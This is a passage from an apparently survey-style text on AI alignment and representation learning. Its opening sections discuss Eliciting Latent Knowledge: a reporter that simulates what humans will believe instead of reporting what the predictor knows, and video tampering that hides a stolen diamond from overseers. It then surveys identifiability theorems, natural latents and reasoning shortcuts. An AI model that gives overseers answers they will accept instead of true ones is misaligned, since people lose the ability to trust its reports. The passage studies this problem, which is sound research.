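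The counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Inserting "not" barely alters a sentence but reverses its meaning, so a correct translation has to change abruptly in response to a small change in the stored text. The penalty works only if similar internal states represent similar situations, and the predictor's training doesn't ensure this.

Other proposals limit how much of the predictor's state the reporter can read, in the hope that locating the diamond takes only a few variables while predicting a human's reaction takes most of the video. But predicting what a human will believe sometimes takes fewer variables than determining what is true. Rewarding reporters for giving different answers in situations that look identical on camera doesn't help either, because a reporter could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick any situation that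 fits the video, and its answers would vary without being true.

A more promising idea is to train a series of predictors, each slightly more capable than the last, and to adapt the reporter a little each time. For a simple predictor, direct translation may well be the easiest way to answer questions. Each later step might then need only a small correction, while switching to human simulation would need a large one. Many machine-learning researchers are optimistic about honesty for similar reasons. The argument fails if a predictor acquires an entirely new way of representing the world, because the old translation doesn't cover it, and adding human simulation for that part may be easier than learning a second translation.

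Other proposals train the reporter on the judgments of better and better evaluators, in the hope that it will extrapolate to the truth. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model with evaluators of varying quality and states the quality each time, so that users can ask for an ideal evaluator's answers during deployment. The Alignment Research Center had objected to similar proposals because a reporter may learn to imitate an evaluator who is somewhat better than those in training but still misses some kinds of tampering. Stating each evaluator's quality makes this less likely, but the reporter may then learn how the training data was produced, which gives it no sound basis for answering at a quality that never occurred in that data.

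Most of these counterexamples assume that human simulation is much simpler or faster to compute than direct translation. Each also adds an unfavourable assumption about the predictor, and some of these are fairly far-fetched. The counterexamples show that none of the proposals meets the Center's standard of working in every case. A proposal that fails only when a predictor stores its knowledge as sentences might still be useful for one that doesn't.

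The Alignment Research Center later tried to distinguish the cases by their causes. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* is about how to tell a prediction that the diamond will stay in the vault from a prediction that it will only appear to. Its *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes how to look for the reason that certain outputs of a predictor occur together. If two cameras both show a diamond, the reason is usually that there is a diamond in front of them, but the reason is different if someone has tampered with them. Gliders are moving patterns in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world, and the same approach is meant to apply to finding a strawberry in a simulation of quantum field theory.

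### An identifier that would know too much

An online essay, *implications of automated ontology identification*, asks what would follow if someone did solve the problem. It considers a method that takes a predictor and a set of human answers to one question, such as "Is the diamond in the vault?", and produces a reporter. The people label only cases from an "easy set", where they can always answer correctly and can recognise that a case is easy. The method has to meet two requirements:

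- *Safety.* The reporter never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no". It may answer "no" when the truth is "yes".
- *Generalisation.* The reporter answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

Random answers would be enough if there were no safety requirement, and a reporter that did not have to generalise could memorise the human answers and say "no" to everything else. The essay also assumes that some simple function of the predictor's internal computation would meet both requirements, so the method only has to find such a function.

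These modest requirements seem to be enough to produce a reporter that is right about every case, including ones far beyond human understanding. By the safety requirement, any new case in which the reporter answers "yes" really is a "yes", so we can add it to the easy set as if a human had labelled it, train a new predictor, and apply the method again. The combined reporters are still safe, because each is safe separately. If a useful predictor exists for every larger easy set, the process can stop only when no cases remain to be answered.

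The essay argues that this is implausible because applying a concept to unfamiliar cases often depends on people's goals. For example, the organisers of a paragliding event distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. Then a very experienced foreign pilot arrived without a local licence. The facts allowed several classifications, and the organisers picked one that suited their purposes. A perfect reporter would have to make such choices the way people would want them made. But its training data contained only factual questions, so it is not clear where it could have learned what people want. The essay concludes that no method of this kind can work from a limited set of easy cases, though it acknowledges having no formal proof.

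Commenters found several gaps in the argument. One is that a series of reporters can keep improving forever without covering every case. Suppose the question is whether an essay in Hungarian is about astrology, and each new reporter can ignore one more blank space at the end of the text. Each reporter answers new cases, but the final result is just the original reporter applied to the text with all trailing spaces removed. The argument's defender accepts this and suggests requiring each step to solve a fixed percentage of the remaining cases, which is a much stronger assumption.

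Small errors also accumulate. If a reporter mislabels one new case in 1,024, then after 524,000 additions we should expect about 500 false labels in the easy set. The defender suggests combining reporters that use different sensors, such as cameras and microphones, so that a false "yes" requires several of them to be wrong at once. This helps only to the extent that their mistakes are independent, and clever tampering could affect all the sensors together.

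Another commenter thinks the repetition is unnecessary. Two possible worlds could have the same answers in all the easy cases but different answers in some harder case. A reporter that receives the same information in both worlds has to answer "no" in that case to be safe. The defender replies that the same argument would show that computers can't learn to tell cats from dogs. That reply is weak because ordinary learning has no guarantee against false answers, and the essay explains elsewhere that this guarantee is what makes its problem harder than ordinary learning.

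The most damaging objection is that the essay begins by excluding any case in which the question has no objective answer, such as a diamond ground to dust inside the vault, but its puzzle about values depends on cases where the question's meaning is unclear. If the exclusion stands, the final reporter never has to make the kind of choice the organisers made. If it is dropped, the essay has assumed that useful predictors exist even for questions without a settled meaning, and its strange conclusion comes from that assumption. Either way, the argument doesn't show that direct translation is impossible for a question as plain as whether the diamond is in the vault.

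A reporter could also answer "ambiguous" in unclear cases, and a planner could restrict itself to plans with a clear "yes". The defender replies that recognising unclear cases takes knowledge of what people value. Suppose a surgical robot could turn a pet dog into its own mirror image, molecule by molecule. Its organs would be in perfect order, but the dog would starve because its body could no longer use any food on Earth. Mirroring a diamond is harmless, and so is moving or turning a dog. A reporter that refused every unfamiliar change would be safe but of little use. To refuse only the dangerous changes, it would need information that distinguishes mirroring a dog from turning it. An owner who had never heard of mirror-image molecules could label thousands of healthy dogs without providing that information.

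## Theorems on when data determine a learned representation

Unlabelled data also leave some questions unanswered, and statisticians can often prove exactly which ones. They call a learned representation identifiable if the data and stated assumptions determine it, except for a specified set of changes such as reordering the variables. The usefulness of such a result depends on which changes are in that set.

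### The rotation example

Suppose that a cart's position and speed, measured from their averages in convenient units, are independent and each have the standard Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. Call them z₁ and z₂. A decoder g turns the pair into a short video clip, x = g(z₁, z₂). Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

Each new variable has mean 0 and variance ½ + ½ = 1. Since they are jointly Gaussian with covariance (Var z₂ − Var z₁)/2 = 0, they are independent. The pair u therefore has the same distribution as the pair z. A second decoder g′ that undoes the rotation and then applies g produces the same clips with the same frequencies, so no amount of video can provide evidence for z over u, even though u₁ mixes position and speed.

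Other distributions don't help if the decoder can be non-linear. We can stretch each latent variable until it is Gaussian, rotate the results, and reverse the stretching. The new variables have the same distribution as before, but each depends on all the old ones.

Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that non-linear mixtures generally do not determine their sources. Locatello and colleagues (2018) made the same point for neural networks in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. A representation is disentangled if each latent variable follows one factor of variation, such as position. A learner that sees only the data x gives the same answer whether x was generated by the factors z or by u, an entangled mixture of them, so if its answer is disentangled for z, it is entangled for u. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled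 Representations* (2020) stresses that infinite data would not change this. But the 2018 theorem covers arbitrary data, and real data may have features that a well-chosen learner can exploit. Later theorems specify which features are enough to determine the representation.

### Data that expose a mixture

Suppose we also film the cart in a second room, where its speeds are distributed as before but its positions are twice as spread out. The variance of z₁ is now 4, so the covariance of u₁ and u₂ is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5. A learner that requires its variables to be independent in both rooms must therefore reject u. This method requires a room label for each clip, but no position labels.

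Non-linear independent component analysis (ICA) uses this kind of information to recover latent variables from non-linear mixtures. *Meta-iLaD* (2026) contains a typical theorem for m latent variables that change over time. It assumes that, given the previous state and the environment, the variables are independent of one another. If there are at least 2m + 1 sufficiently different environments, a learner can recover each variable separately. The number comes from counting equations:

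1. Let z be the true variables and ẑ the recovered ones. If the recovered variables are independent, their log-density is a sum of terms that each contain only one of them. Differentiating it by ẑᵢ and then by a different ẑⱼ gives zero.
2. Written in terms of the true variables, this equation has two unknowns for each z_k: the product (∂z_k/∂ẑᵢ)(∂z_k/∂ẑⱼ) and the second derivative ∂²z_k/∂ẑᵢ∂ẑⱼ. Their coefficients depend on the environment.
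3. One more term comes from the change of variables. It is the same in every environment, so we can remove it by subtracting one environment's equation from another's.
4. With 2m + 1 environments, this leaves 2m equations in 2m unknowns. If the equations are linearly independent, every unknown is zero, so no true variable depends on two recovered ones.

The learner therefore recovers the true variables in some order, each possibly stretched or reversed. For the cart's two variables, this takes five environments that differ in the right ways. For Gaussian variables, this condition fails if only the spreads change, not the averages.

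Changes over time can also help detect the rotation. Suppose that from one frame to the next, z₁ keeps 0.9 of its value and z₂ keeps 0.5, with independent noise added to each. The covariance between the present u₁ and the previous u₂ is then (0.5 − 0.9)/2 = −0.2, so u₁ and u₂ do not evolve separately, and a learner that requires separate evolution can reject them. If z₁ and z₂ kept the same fraction, the covariance would be zero and the rotation would again be undetectable.

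Real positions and speeds do not evolve separately, because speed changes position. Causal representation learning allows latent variables to affect one another, and often relies on interventions to tell them apart. Suppose a forklift's load affects its speed, and a manager changes how the warehouse assigns loads. Write p for the probability density before the change and p̃ for the density after it. The decoder distorts both densities by the same factor, so

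p(x)/p̃(x) = [p(load) p(speed | load)] / [p̃(load) p(speed | load)] = p(load)/p̃(load).

A program can estimate the left-hand side from video, and the right-hand side depends only on the load. If the manager instead changes how speed depends on load, the ratio depends on both variables, and the recovered "speed" may still depend partly on the load. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (2026) notes that some theorems recover every variable individually, while others recover them only up to mixing with their causes or neighbours. It also notes that interventions require some control over the process that generates the data. Unlike the warehouse manager, someone who trains a network on old web pages lacks that control.

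Differences between classes may be easier to find. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng et al., 2025) shows that hidden concepts can be identified without assumptions about the form of the functions involved, provided the classes are diverse enough. If they are diverse enough for only some of the concepts, comparing a few classes can still identify those.

### World-models that predict in latent space

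A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns from pairs of related observations, such as two frames of a video, by making their representations predictable from each other, without having to reconstruct the pixels. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) analyses a version that also pushes the representation towards a standard Gaussian distribution, which stops it from collapsing to a constant.

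They assume independent standard Gaussian latent variables that change according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the same for every variable. Let h be the whole map from the true latent variables to the learned ones. Training minimises the average of ‖h(z′) − h(z)‖², subject to h(z) being standard Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues prove that the minimum is reached exactly when h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

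The proof uses the fact that nonlinear functions of a Gaussian variable are harder to predict than linear ones. With the variance fixed, minimising the distance between h(z) and h(z′) means maximising their correlation. A linear function has correlation ρ. Any other function can be written as a sum of linear, quadratic, cubic and higher parts (Hermite polynomials), which have correlations ρ, ρ², ρ³ and so on. If ρ is 0.9, a purely quadratic feature has a correlation of only 0.81. Training to the optimum therefore makes h linear, but does not determine its rotation, because all rotations are equally optimal.

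This result holds only for Gaussian latent variables, at least among worlds whose variables are independent, have stable statistics and change with additive noise. Linear ICA, by contrast, fails only for the Gaussian distribution. Klindt and colleagues argue that many important quantities are sums of small effects and so tend to be Gaussian, but they concede that nobody can establish this from the observations alone.

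In simulations, Klindt and colleagues recovered up to 2,048 latent variables almost perfectly. They also ran tests on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from the Gaussian process, a linear function of the representation explained up to 95 per cent of the variance in the angles. When the images came from a controller moving the arm towards goals, the overall fit between angles and representation never exceeded 50 per cent. Such a controller moves the arm through only some of its possible positions, and the movements violate several of the theorem's assumptions.

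The size of the representation also matters. In a simulated world with eight latent variables, networks with fewer than eight outputs kept some of the variables almost intact and lost the rest. Klindt and colleagues do not know what determines which variables survive, so a network could drop one that a safety rule depends on.

A world-model for planning also has to represent the effects of actions. In *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) study latent states that follow z_{t+1} = Az_t + Ba_t + noise, where a_t is the action. They prove that, under two main conditions, training can recover both the state and the effects of actions, up to one shared rotation.

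The actions must vary even when the state is the same. Suppose a robot's controller always chooses a = Kz. Then for any matrix M,

(A + MK)z + (B − M)a = Az + Ba,

so A + MK and B − M fit the data as well as A and B do. These world-models agree about everything the controller has done and disagree about what would happen if it did something else, which is what a planner needs to know. If the actions vary only slightly, a small training error can hide a much larger error about untried actions. Adding random variation to the actions would help, although it may be costly or dangerous on a real machine.

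The other condition excludes curved features. It fails if the present state and action predict 90 per cent of the variance in one latent variable and 80 per cent in another, because a quadratic feature of the first would be 0.9² = 81 per cent predictable, more than the second variable itself.

These theorems describe the best possible result of training, and current systems fall well short of it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained small networks to read physical quantities from the latent states of three systems. Position errors were between 0 and 7 per cent of a chance baseline in most conditions, but velocity errors were between 3 and 22 per cent, and larger when the systems had learned from images. One of the systems, LeWM, is a JEPA with the same kind of Gaussian constraint. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest the theorems' assumptions may not fit the tasks, or the software may not do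 quite what the theory describes.

### Networks that predict labels or words

Language models and image classifiers usually end with the same calculation. The network turns the input x into a vector f(x), gives each possible output y a vector g(y), and sets

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_{y′} exp(f(x)·g(y′)).

For a language model, x is the text so far and y is the next token, a word or a fragment of one. Suppose two networks, (f, g) and (f′, g′), give every output the same probability for every input. Choose a reference output y₀. Taking logarithms and subtracting removes the denominator:

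f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀)).

If f(x) has M coordinates and there are M outputs y whose difference vectors g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent, the corresponding M equations determine f(x) as Af′(x), where the matrix A does not depend on x. A is invertible under a similar condition on the inputs. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) review this theorem in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* and note that its diversity condition is easy to meet. For example, GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer coordinates.

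This helps to explain a familiar pattern in language models, where the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". An invertible matrix keeps parallel lines parallel. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under suitable conditions, such linear properties hold either in all the networks that make the same predictions or in none of them. But an invertible matrix can also rotate or mix the coordinates, so the theorem does not fix the meaning of any single coordinate. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) finds a similar limit for the information a network needs to predict the next token, which linear regression can identify only up to an invertible change.

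The theorem also requires identical predictions. Nielsen and colleagues show that networks with nearly identical predictions can still have very different representations. In their construction, each label's vector points in its own direction, and the vectors of the inputs with that label cluster nearby. A second network assigns the same directions to the labels in a different order. If the label vectors are short, the networks disagree about which wrong labels are most plausible. As the label vectors get longer, the probabilities of all the wrong labels shrink towards zero, and so does the difference between the networks' predictions, but the input clusters don't move. In one test, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while a measure of linear similarity that equals 1 for equivalent representations stayed at about 0.001.

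Real networks can differ in a similar way. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with two-dimensional representations and found two with almost the same test loss but different arrangements of the classes. In one, trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in the other, between automobiles and horses. Two models are guaranteed to have similar representations if their output probabilities are close enough under a different measure, which also counts differences in the logarithms of very small probabilities. For a language model, this would mean checking tokens that almost never occur. The trained image classifiers were not close enough under this measure for the guarantee to be informative.

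Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, connect such vectors to human concepts. They assume that text comes from latent concepts with separate values, such as the topics "sports" and "politics". If c₁, c₂ and so on are all the possible combinations of values, they prove that

f(x) ≈ A[log p(c = cᵢ | x)]ᵢ + b,

where the brackets contain one entry per combination. The approximation needs the text to almost reveal the concepts, along with some further conditions on how much the probabilities vary. It gives a reason to expect simple linear methods to find concepts in language models.

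Thirty yes-or-no concepts have more than a billion combinations, so the formula's matrix must discard information if it maps them to a few thousand coordinates. The formula also does not determine how to divide the combinations into concepts. Suppose the concepts are language (English or French) and tone (friendly or hostile). We could replace tone with a concept that is true of friendly English and hostile French. The four combinations would be the same, so the formula would fit equally well. Lewis's naturalness criterion would favour tone, but the theorem has no such criterion.

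### Supplying the names

Even when a learner succeeds completely, with one variable following the cart's position and the other its speed, the data do not determine which variable is which, or whether a high value of the position variable means left or right. To settle the direction, someone has to find a clip in which the cart is visibly at the right-hand end and check the position variable's value. This is the problem of the reversed shelves again. No stronger identifiability theorem would remove it, because reordering and reversing the variables changes no observation.

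The theorems greatly reduce the number of labels needed to identify the true variables in the learned representation. If the learned variables are Qz, a fixed linear formula recovers any one true variable from them. For N latent variables, N labelled examples are enough to find that formula, as long as their latent states are linearly independent. Without the theorems, the relation between learned and true variables could be nonlinear anywhere, and labels in one region would be little help in another.

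The examples must still cover every direction that matters. In the SmartVault, "the diamond is there" and "the camera shows a diamond" might be separate variables, both easy to read from the predictor's state. But without a labelled case of tampering, a formula for either one would fit the labels.

Some tasks do not require naming the variables. Klindt and colleagues prove that planning in the rotated variables gives the same plans as planning in the true ones if rotation does not change the costs. The distance between the present state and a goal state is such a cost, so a robot can try to reach the situation shown in a picture without anyone knowing which variable is which. A speed limit, however, applies to one variable, which somebody has to identify.

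### Natural latents

The theorems so far compare a learned representation with the variables that generated the data. Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025) instead compares two agents and makes no assumption about the true variables. The agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses.

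Two conditions are important:

- *Mediation.* X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent variable, which therefore accounts for everything they have in common.
- *Redundancy.* X₁ alone is enough to determine the latent variable, and so is X₂ alone.

A natural latent satisfies both. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two separate portions of a gas in equilibrium. Either portion is enough to determine the temperature, and given the temperature, one portion provides no further information about the other. The temperature is therefore a natural latent, at least approximately.

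Either condition is easy to meet alone. X₁ mediates between X₁ and X₂, because someone who knows X₁ learns nothing more about it from X₂. A constant is redundant, because anyone can compute it from any variable.

### Why a mediator determines every redundant variable

Suppose Λ is a mediator and Λ′ is redundant, so that Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Assume for simplicity that Λ′ has separate values, and fix a value λ of Λ. Given λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). For any value v,

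P(Λ′ = v | λ) = P(f₁(X₁) = v and f₂(X₂) = v | λ)
= P(f₁(X₁) = v | λ) · P(f₂(X₂) = v | λ)
= P(Λ′ = v | λ)².

Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so given λ, one value of Λ′ has probability 1 and all the others have probability 0. Therefore Λ determines Λ′.

The translation theorem follows. When Alice's and Bob's latent variables both mediate, Alice's is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever he chooses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

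- *If.* Alice's variable is redundant and Bob's is a mediator, so Bob's determines Alice's.
- *Only if.* Bob could use X₁ as his latent variable, or X₂, since both are mediators. The guarantee covers these choices, so X₁ alone must determine Alice's variable, and X₂ alone must too. This is redundancy.

If Bob's variable is also natural, each determines the other, and they differ only in how they label the same possibilities.

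The proof also suggests that we can translate any value of Bob's variable into Alice's by generating an X₁ that is possible under Bob's world-model given that value, then applying Alice's function f₁. Every such X₁ gives the same answer. Alice doesn't have to understand how Bob's variable works, because f₁ takes only the observation as input. But X₁ has to be the same observation for both of them. If the software has connected Bob's two cameras the wrong way round, the translation will contain the same mistake.

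### The approximate version

Few real variables meet the conditions exactly. Write H(Y | X) for the entropy of Y given X, the average number of bits someone who knows X still needs to specify Y. Write I(X; Y | Z) for the information that X and Y share given Z. Then

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂).

The first term on the right is the error in mediation, and the other two are the errors in redundancy. If all three are small, Λ almost determines Λ′. The proof has three steps:

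1. H(Λ′ | Λ) = I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | Λ, X₁), and the last term is at most H(Λ′ | X₁), because extra knowledge cannot increase entropy.
2. I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) is at most the information that X₁ shares with Λ′ and X₂ together, which is I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ, X₂).
3. I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ, X₂) is at most H(Λ′ | X₂), because Λ′ cannot share more information than remains in it. Adding up the terms gives the bound.

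Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the theorem with a coin whose bias Λ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Let X₁ and X₂ be two batches of 1,000 flips each, and let Λ′ be the median of the first batch, which shows whether heads or tails was in the majority. The flips are independent given Λ, so mediation is exact. The first batch determines Λ′ exactly. The second nearly always has the same majority, and the remaining uncertainty about Λ′, computed with a short program, is 0.058 bits.

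We can check this roughly by hand. A batch of 1,000 flips lets us estimate the bias to within about 1/√1000, or 0.03. The majority is substantially uncertain only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half, which has probability 0.06, and the uncertainty is then at most one bit.

If we bound both redundancy errors by 0.058 bits, the bias determines the median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The first batch's error is exactly zero, so we can lower this bound to 0.058 bits.

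The median is redundant but not natural, because the batches are still correlated once we know which side has the majority. If the first batch has 900 heads, the second probably has about 900 too. A more detailed summary, such as the bias to one decimal place, mediates better but is harder to recover, because estimates from two batches can round to different values.

### When the agents only nearly agree

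The theorem allows for errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that the agents agree on the probabilities of the observations. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives an example of what can go wrong when they don't agree. A channel takes in a million random bits, X₁, and outputs a million bits, X₂. Alice is almost sure that the output equals the input, but assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to the channel being broken and the output being independent noise. Bob is almost sure that the channel is broken in this way, and assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to the output equalling the input.

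For Alice, the whole message is an approximate natural latent, because both ends almost certainly contain it. For Bob, the empty latent variable is an approximate natural latent, because the two ends have almost nothing in common. The errors are about a billionth of a bit in both cases. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between Alice's and Bob's probabilities is only about 50 bits in either direction, yet their latent variables differ by a million bits.

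One commenter objects that Alice and Bob hold very different views of the world, so we should expect them to use different concepts. Another suggests that a sensible agent would keep the working and broken channels as two hypotheses, each with its own latent variable. The first objection is fair, since 50 bits corresponds to odds of about a quadrillion to one. But for long recordings, 50 bits is a tiny part of the total prediction error, and a designer who compared two world-models by that error could easily miss the difference. The essay also describes a way to construct natural latents that limits the damage, though the bound weakens as the number of observed variables grows.

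### The choice of parts

Alice and Bob also have to divide their observations the same way. Suppose a, b and c are independent random bits, and a recording contains them in the order a, b, a, c. If we split the recording in the middle, the parts are (a, b) and (a, c), and a is a natural latent. If we instead put the first and third bits in one part and the second and fourth in the other, the parts are (a, a) and (b, c). These parts are independent, so the only natural latent is a constant.

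Wentworth and Lorell give a similar example with a die of unknown bias. One roll reveals very little about the bias, so the bias is far from redundant over single rolls, but it is approximately natural over two batches of 500 rolls. Observations from two cameras or two distant portions of gas have an obvious division, while a page of text can be divided in many ways.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation relaxes this requirement by allowing a separate latent variable for every subset of the observations. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* illustrates it with 36 points in two groups of clusters, four clusters in all, each with the same shape. One variable gives the shape, others locate the groups, and others locate the clusters within each group. A good condensation stores each piece of information only with the points it affects. In a perfect one, any single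 point determines all the variables that affect it. If two agents have perfect condensations of the same data, each agent's variable for a subset is a function of the other's variables for that subset and every larger subset containing it. Agreement on natural latents is the special case with one variable shared by all the observations. The agents still have to agree on what the individual observations are.

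### Whether a natural latent exists

An exact natural latent exists only if some quantity is computable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that quantity. *Two Classical Answers to “What do Two Variables Share?”* relates these two conditions to older concepts in information theory. Peter Gács and János Körner measured the most information that can be computed exactly from either variable alone, and Aaron Wyner measured the least information that makes the two independent. An exact natural latent requires these amounts to be equal, and for most distributions they are not. Correlated Gaussian variables, for example, have no exact natural latent unless the correlation is perfect.

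*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* points out that one per cent of noise can destroy an exact natural latent. Suppose X₁ is a random bit and X₂ is a copy that is wrong one time in a hundred. No quantity except a constant can be computed exactly from each variable alone. But X₁ still mediates exactly between the two, and someone who sees only X₂ is missing just 0.08 bits of information about X₁. The theory therefore depends on its approximate version, and whether the errors are small enough is a separate question for each concept.

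One possible extension has not yet been proved. A weaker form of redundancy allows the latent variable to contain some randomness, provided that either observation alone gives as much information about it as both together. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that whenever an approximate natural latent of this weaker kind exists, one of the stronger kind does too. In an update to the post announcing *Natural Latents*, they report a fatal flaw in the proof.

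A good natural latent may not be the variable a designer needs. In an online discussion of *Natural Latents*, one participant points out that people often care about things that ordinary sensors come nowhere near determining. If a thief makes two SmartVault cameras play old recordings, nobody can work out from either feed whether the diamond is there. The diamond's presence therefore fails the redundancy condition, and the theorem does not guarantee that the predictor has a variable for it.

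## Experiments in which the intended concepts are known

A neuro-symbolic system combines a neural network with logical rules written by people. The network turns an input, such as a photograph, into values for named concepts, and the rules turn those values into an answer. In the usual experiment, researchers train the network on inputs and correct answers but give it no labels for the concepts. They know what each concept should mean, because they named it and wrote the rules for it. After training, they can compare the network's concept values with the right ones and count the mistakes.

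*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), an introduction to the subject, uses driving as its main example. The inputs are dashcam pictures from the BDD-OIA dataset, and the simplified rule is that the car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A network that labels every red light as a pedestrian and every pedestrian as a red light always gives the right answer. So does a network that labels both as red lights. Both networks take a reasoning shortcut, in which the answers are correct and obey the rules but the concepts have the wrong meaning.

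The error shows up when someone reuses the concepts. If engineers put the network in an ambulance, whose rules let it pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will then drive on when there are pedestrians in the road. Likewise, a valid proof that the car stops whenever *pedestrian* is true would be about red lights, just as the solvent proof was about the wrong shelf.

### Exclusive-or and sum

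The smallest examples use pictures of two handwritten bits. One network reads each bit separately, and a rule computes the answer from the two readings. In one task the answer is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. In the other it is their sum. If the network reads all 0s alike and all 1s alike, it can read them in only four ways:

| Reads 0 as | Reads 1 as | Exclusive-or is right for | Sum is right for |
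|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | all pairs | all pairs |
| 1 | 0 | all pairs | 01 and 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 00 and 11 | 00 |
| 1 | 1 | 00 and 11 | 11 |

For exclusive-or, swapping 0 and 1 everywhere gives the right answer for every possible pair, so more training data cannot rule out the swap. Like the reversed row of shelves, the swap is a symmetry of the rule. For the sum, only the correct reading gets every pair right. But if the training data contained only the mixed pairs 01 and 10, the swap would fit that data too.

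These results depend on the network reading each bit separately. A network that looks at both bits at once can report any pair of bits for each input pair. In the exclusive-or task, two pairs have the answer 0 and two have the answer 1, so each input pair has two acceptable reports. That makes 2⁴ = 16 ways to get every answer right, and 15 of them are shortcuts. In the sum task, only 01 and 10 share an answer, so there are four ways to get every answer right, and three of them are shortcuts. One of these shortcuts always reports the bits in reverse order.

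Training doesn't favour the right reading over the shortcuts. In a common design, the network gives each combination of concept values c a probability p(c | x) for the input x, and the system computes the probability of an answer y as

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x), summed over the combinations c that imply y.

Training makes the right answers more probable. An answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the combinations that imply it, and how the network divides the probability among those combinations doesn't affect the sum.

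### Counting the shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues give a general formula. Let g be the true combination of concepts in an input and β(g) the answer that the rules assign to it. A map α describes how the network misreads concepts, so that it reports α(g) when the truth is g. Suppose that every input determines its true concepts, and that the concepts determine the answer. The number of shortcuts is then

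Σ_α 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data] − 1.

The sum covers every map the network can learn. The bracket equals 1 if the map gets all the training answers right and 0 otherwise, and the final −1 removes the correct map from the count.

If the network can learn any map and every combination of concepts occurs in training, each group of M combinations with the same answer multiplies the number of acceptable maps by M^M. In the driving task with two concepts, three combinations mean "stop" and one means "go", so there are 3³ × 1 = 27 acceptable maps, of which 26 are shortcuts. If the concept *green light*, which the rule does not mention, is added, six combinations mean "stop" and two mean "go", and the number of acceptable maps rises to 6⁶ × 2² = 186,624.

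The formula also shows ways to reduce the count, such as changing the rules. If the answer to the two-bit task were 2c₁ + c₂, each pair would have a different answer and no shortcut would be possible.

Another way is to collect different data. Suppose a network learns to add handwritten digits from just two kinds of example, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It can read 4 and 5 as any two digits that add up to 9, which gives 10 possibilities, and 3 and 2 as any two that add up to 5, which gives 6. So 60 readings fit the examples, including one that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 rules out all 59 wrong readings. The first forces the network to read 5 correctly, and therefore 4, and the second then forces it to read 3 correctly, and therefore 2.

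Restricting the network can be just as effective, as the exclusive-or task showed. In the driving task, if the *red light* unit received only the parts of each picture showing traffic lights, and the *pedestrian* unit only the parts showing people, only the correct map would remain. But engineers would first have to separate the lights from the people in each picture, which is most of what the concepts were meant to do.

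The formula counts only maps that always give the same output for the same g. A network can also spread its probability over several maps, and a blend of shortcuts is itself a shortcut. Marconato and colleagues review a theorem that covers these blends. If the count is zero, every network that fits infinite data perfectly has the right concepts, provided that the system is always less certain of its answer when it divides its probability between combinations with different answers. The sum of probabilities above has this property, but some systems that use fuzzy logic do not.

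For finite data, they review a result about systems that apply one recogniser to k separate images. It requires that k copies of one concept never have the same answer as k copies of another. Addition meets this condition, but exclusive-or doesn't, because 00 and 11 have the same answer. When the condition holds, the concept error is at most about the k-th root of the answer error, because a network that misreads a digit with probability e misreads two copies of it with probability e², which must produce some wrong answers. The bound is weak, since with two images and 1 per cent of answers wrong, it allows roughly 10 per cent of the digits to be wrong, up to a constant factor.

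### How hard it is to check a task

The number of maps grows too fast to check them by hand. The benchmark suite rsbench, which collects tasks that are prone to shortcuts, includes a tool called countrss that converts the formula into a large logical one and estimates how many solutions it has. Designers can run countrss before training anything. But it assumes that the network processes each object separately, because otherwise the logical formula would be far too big.

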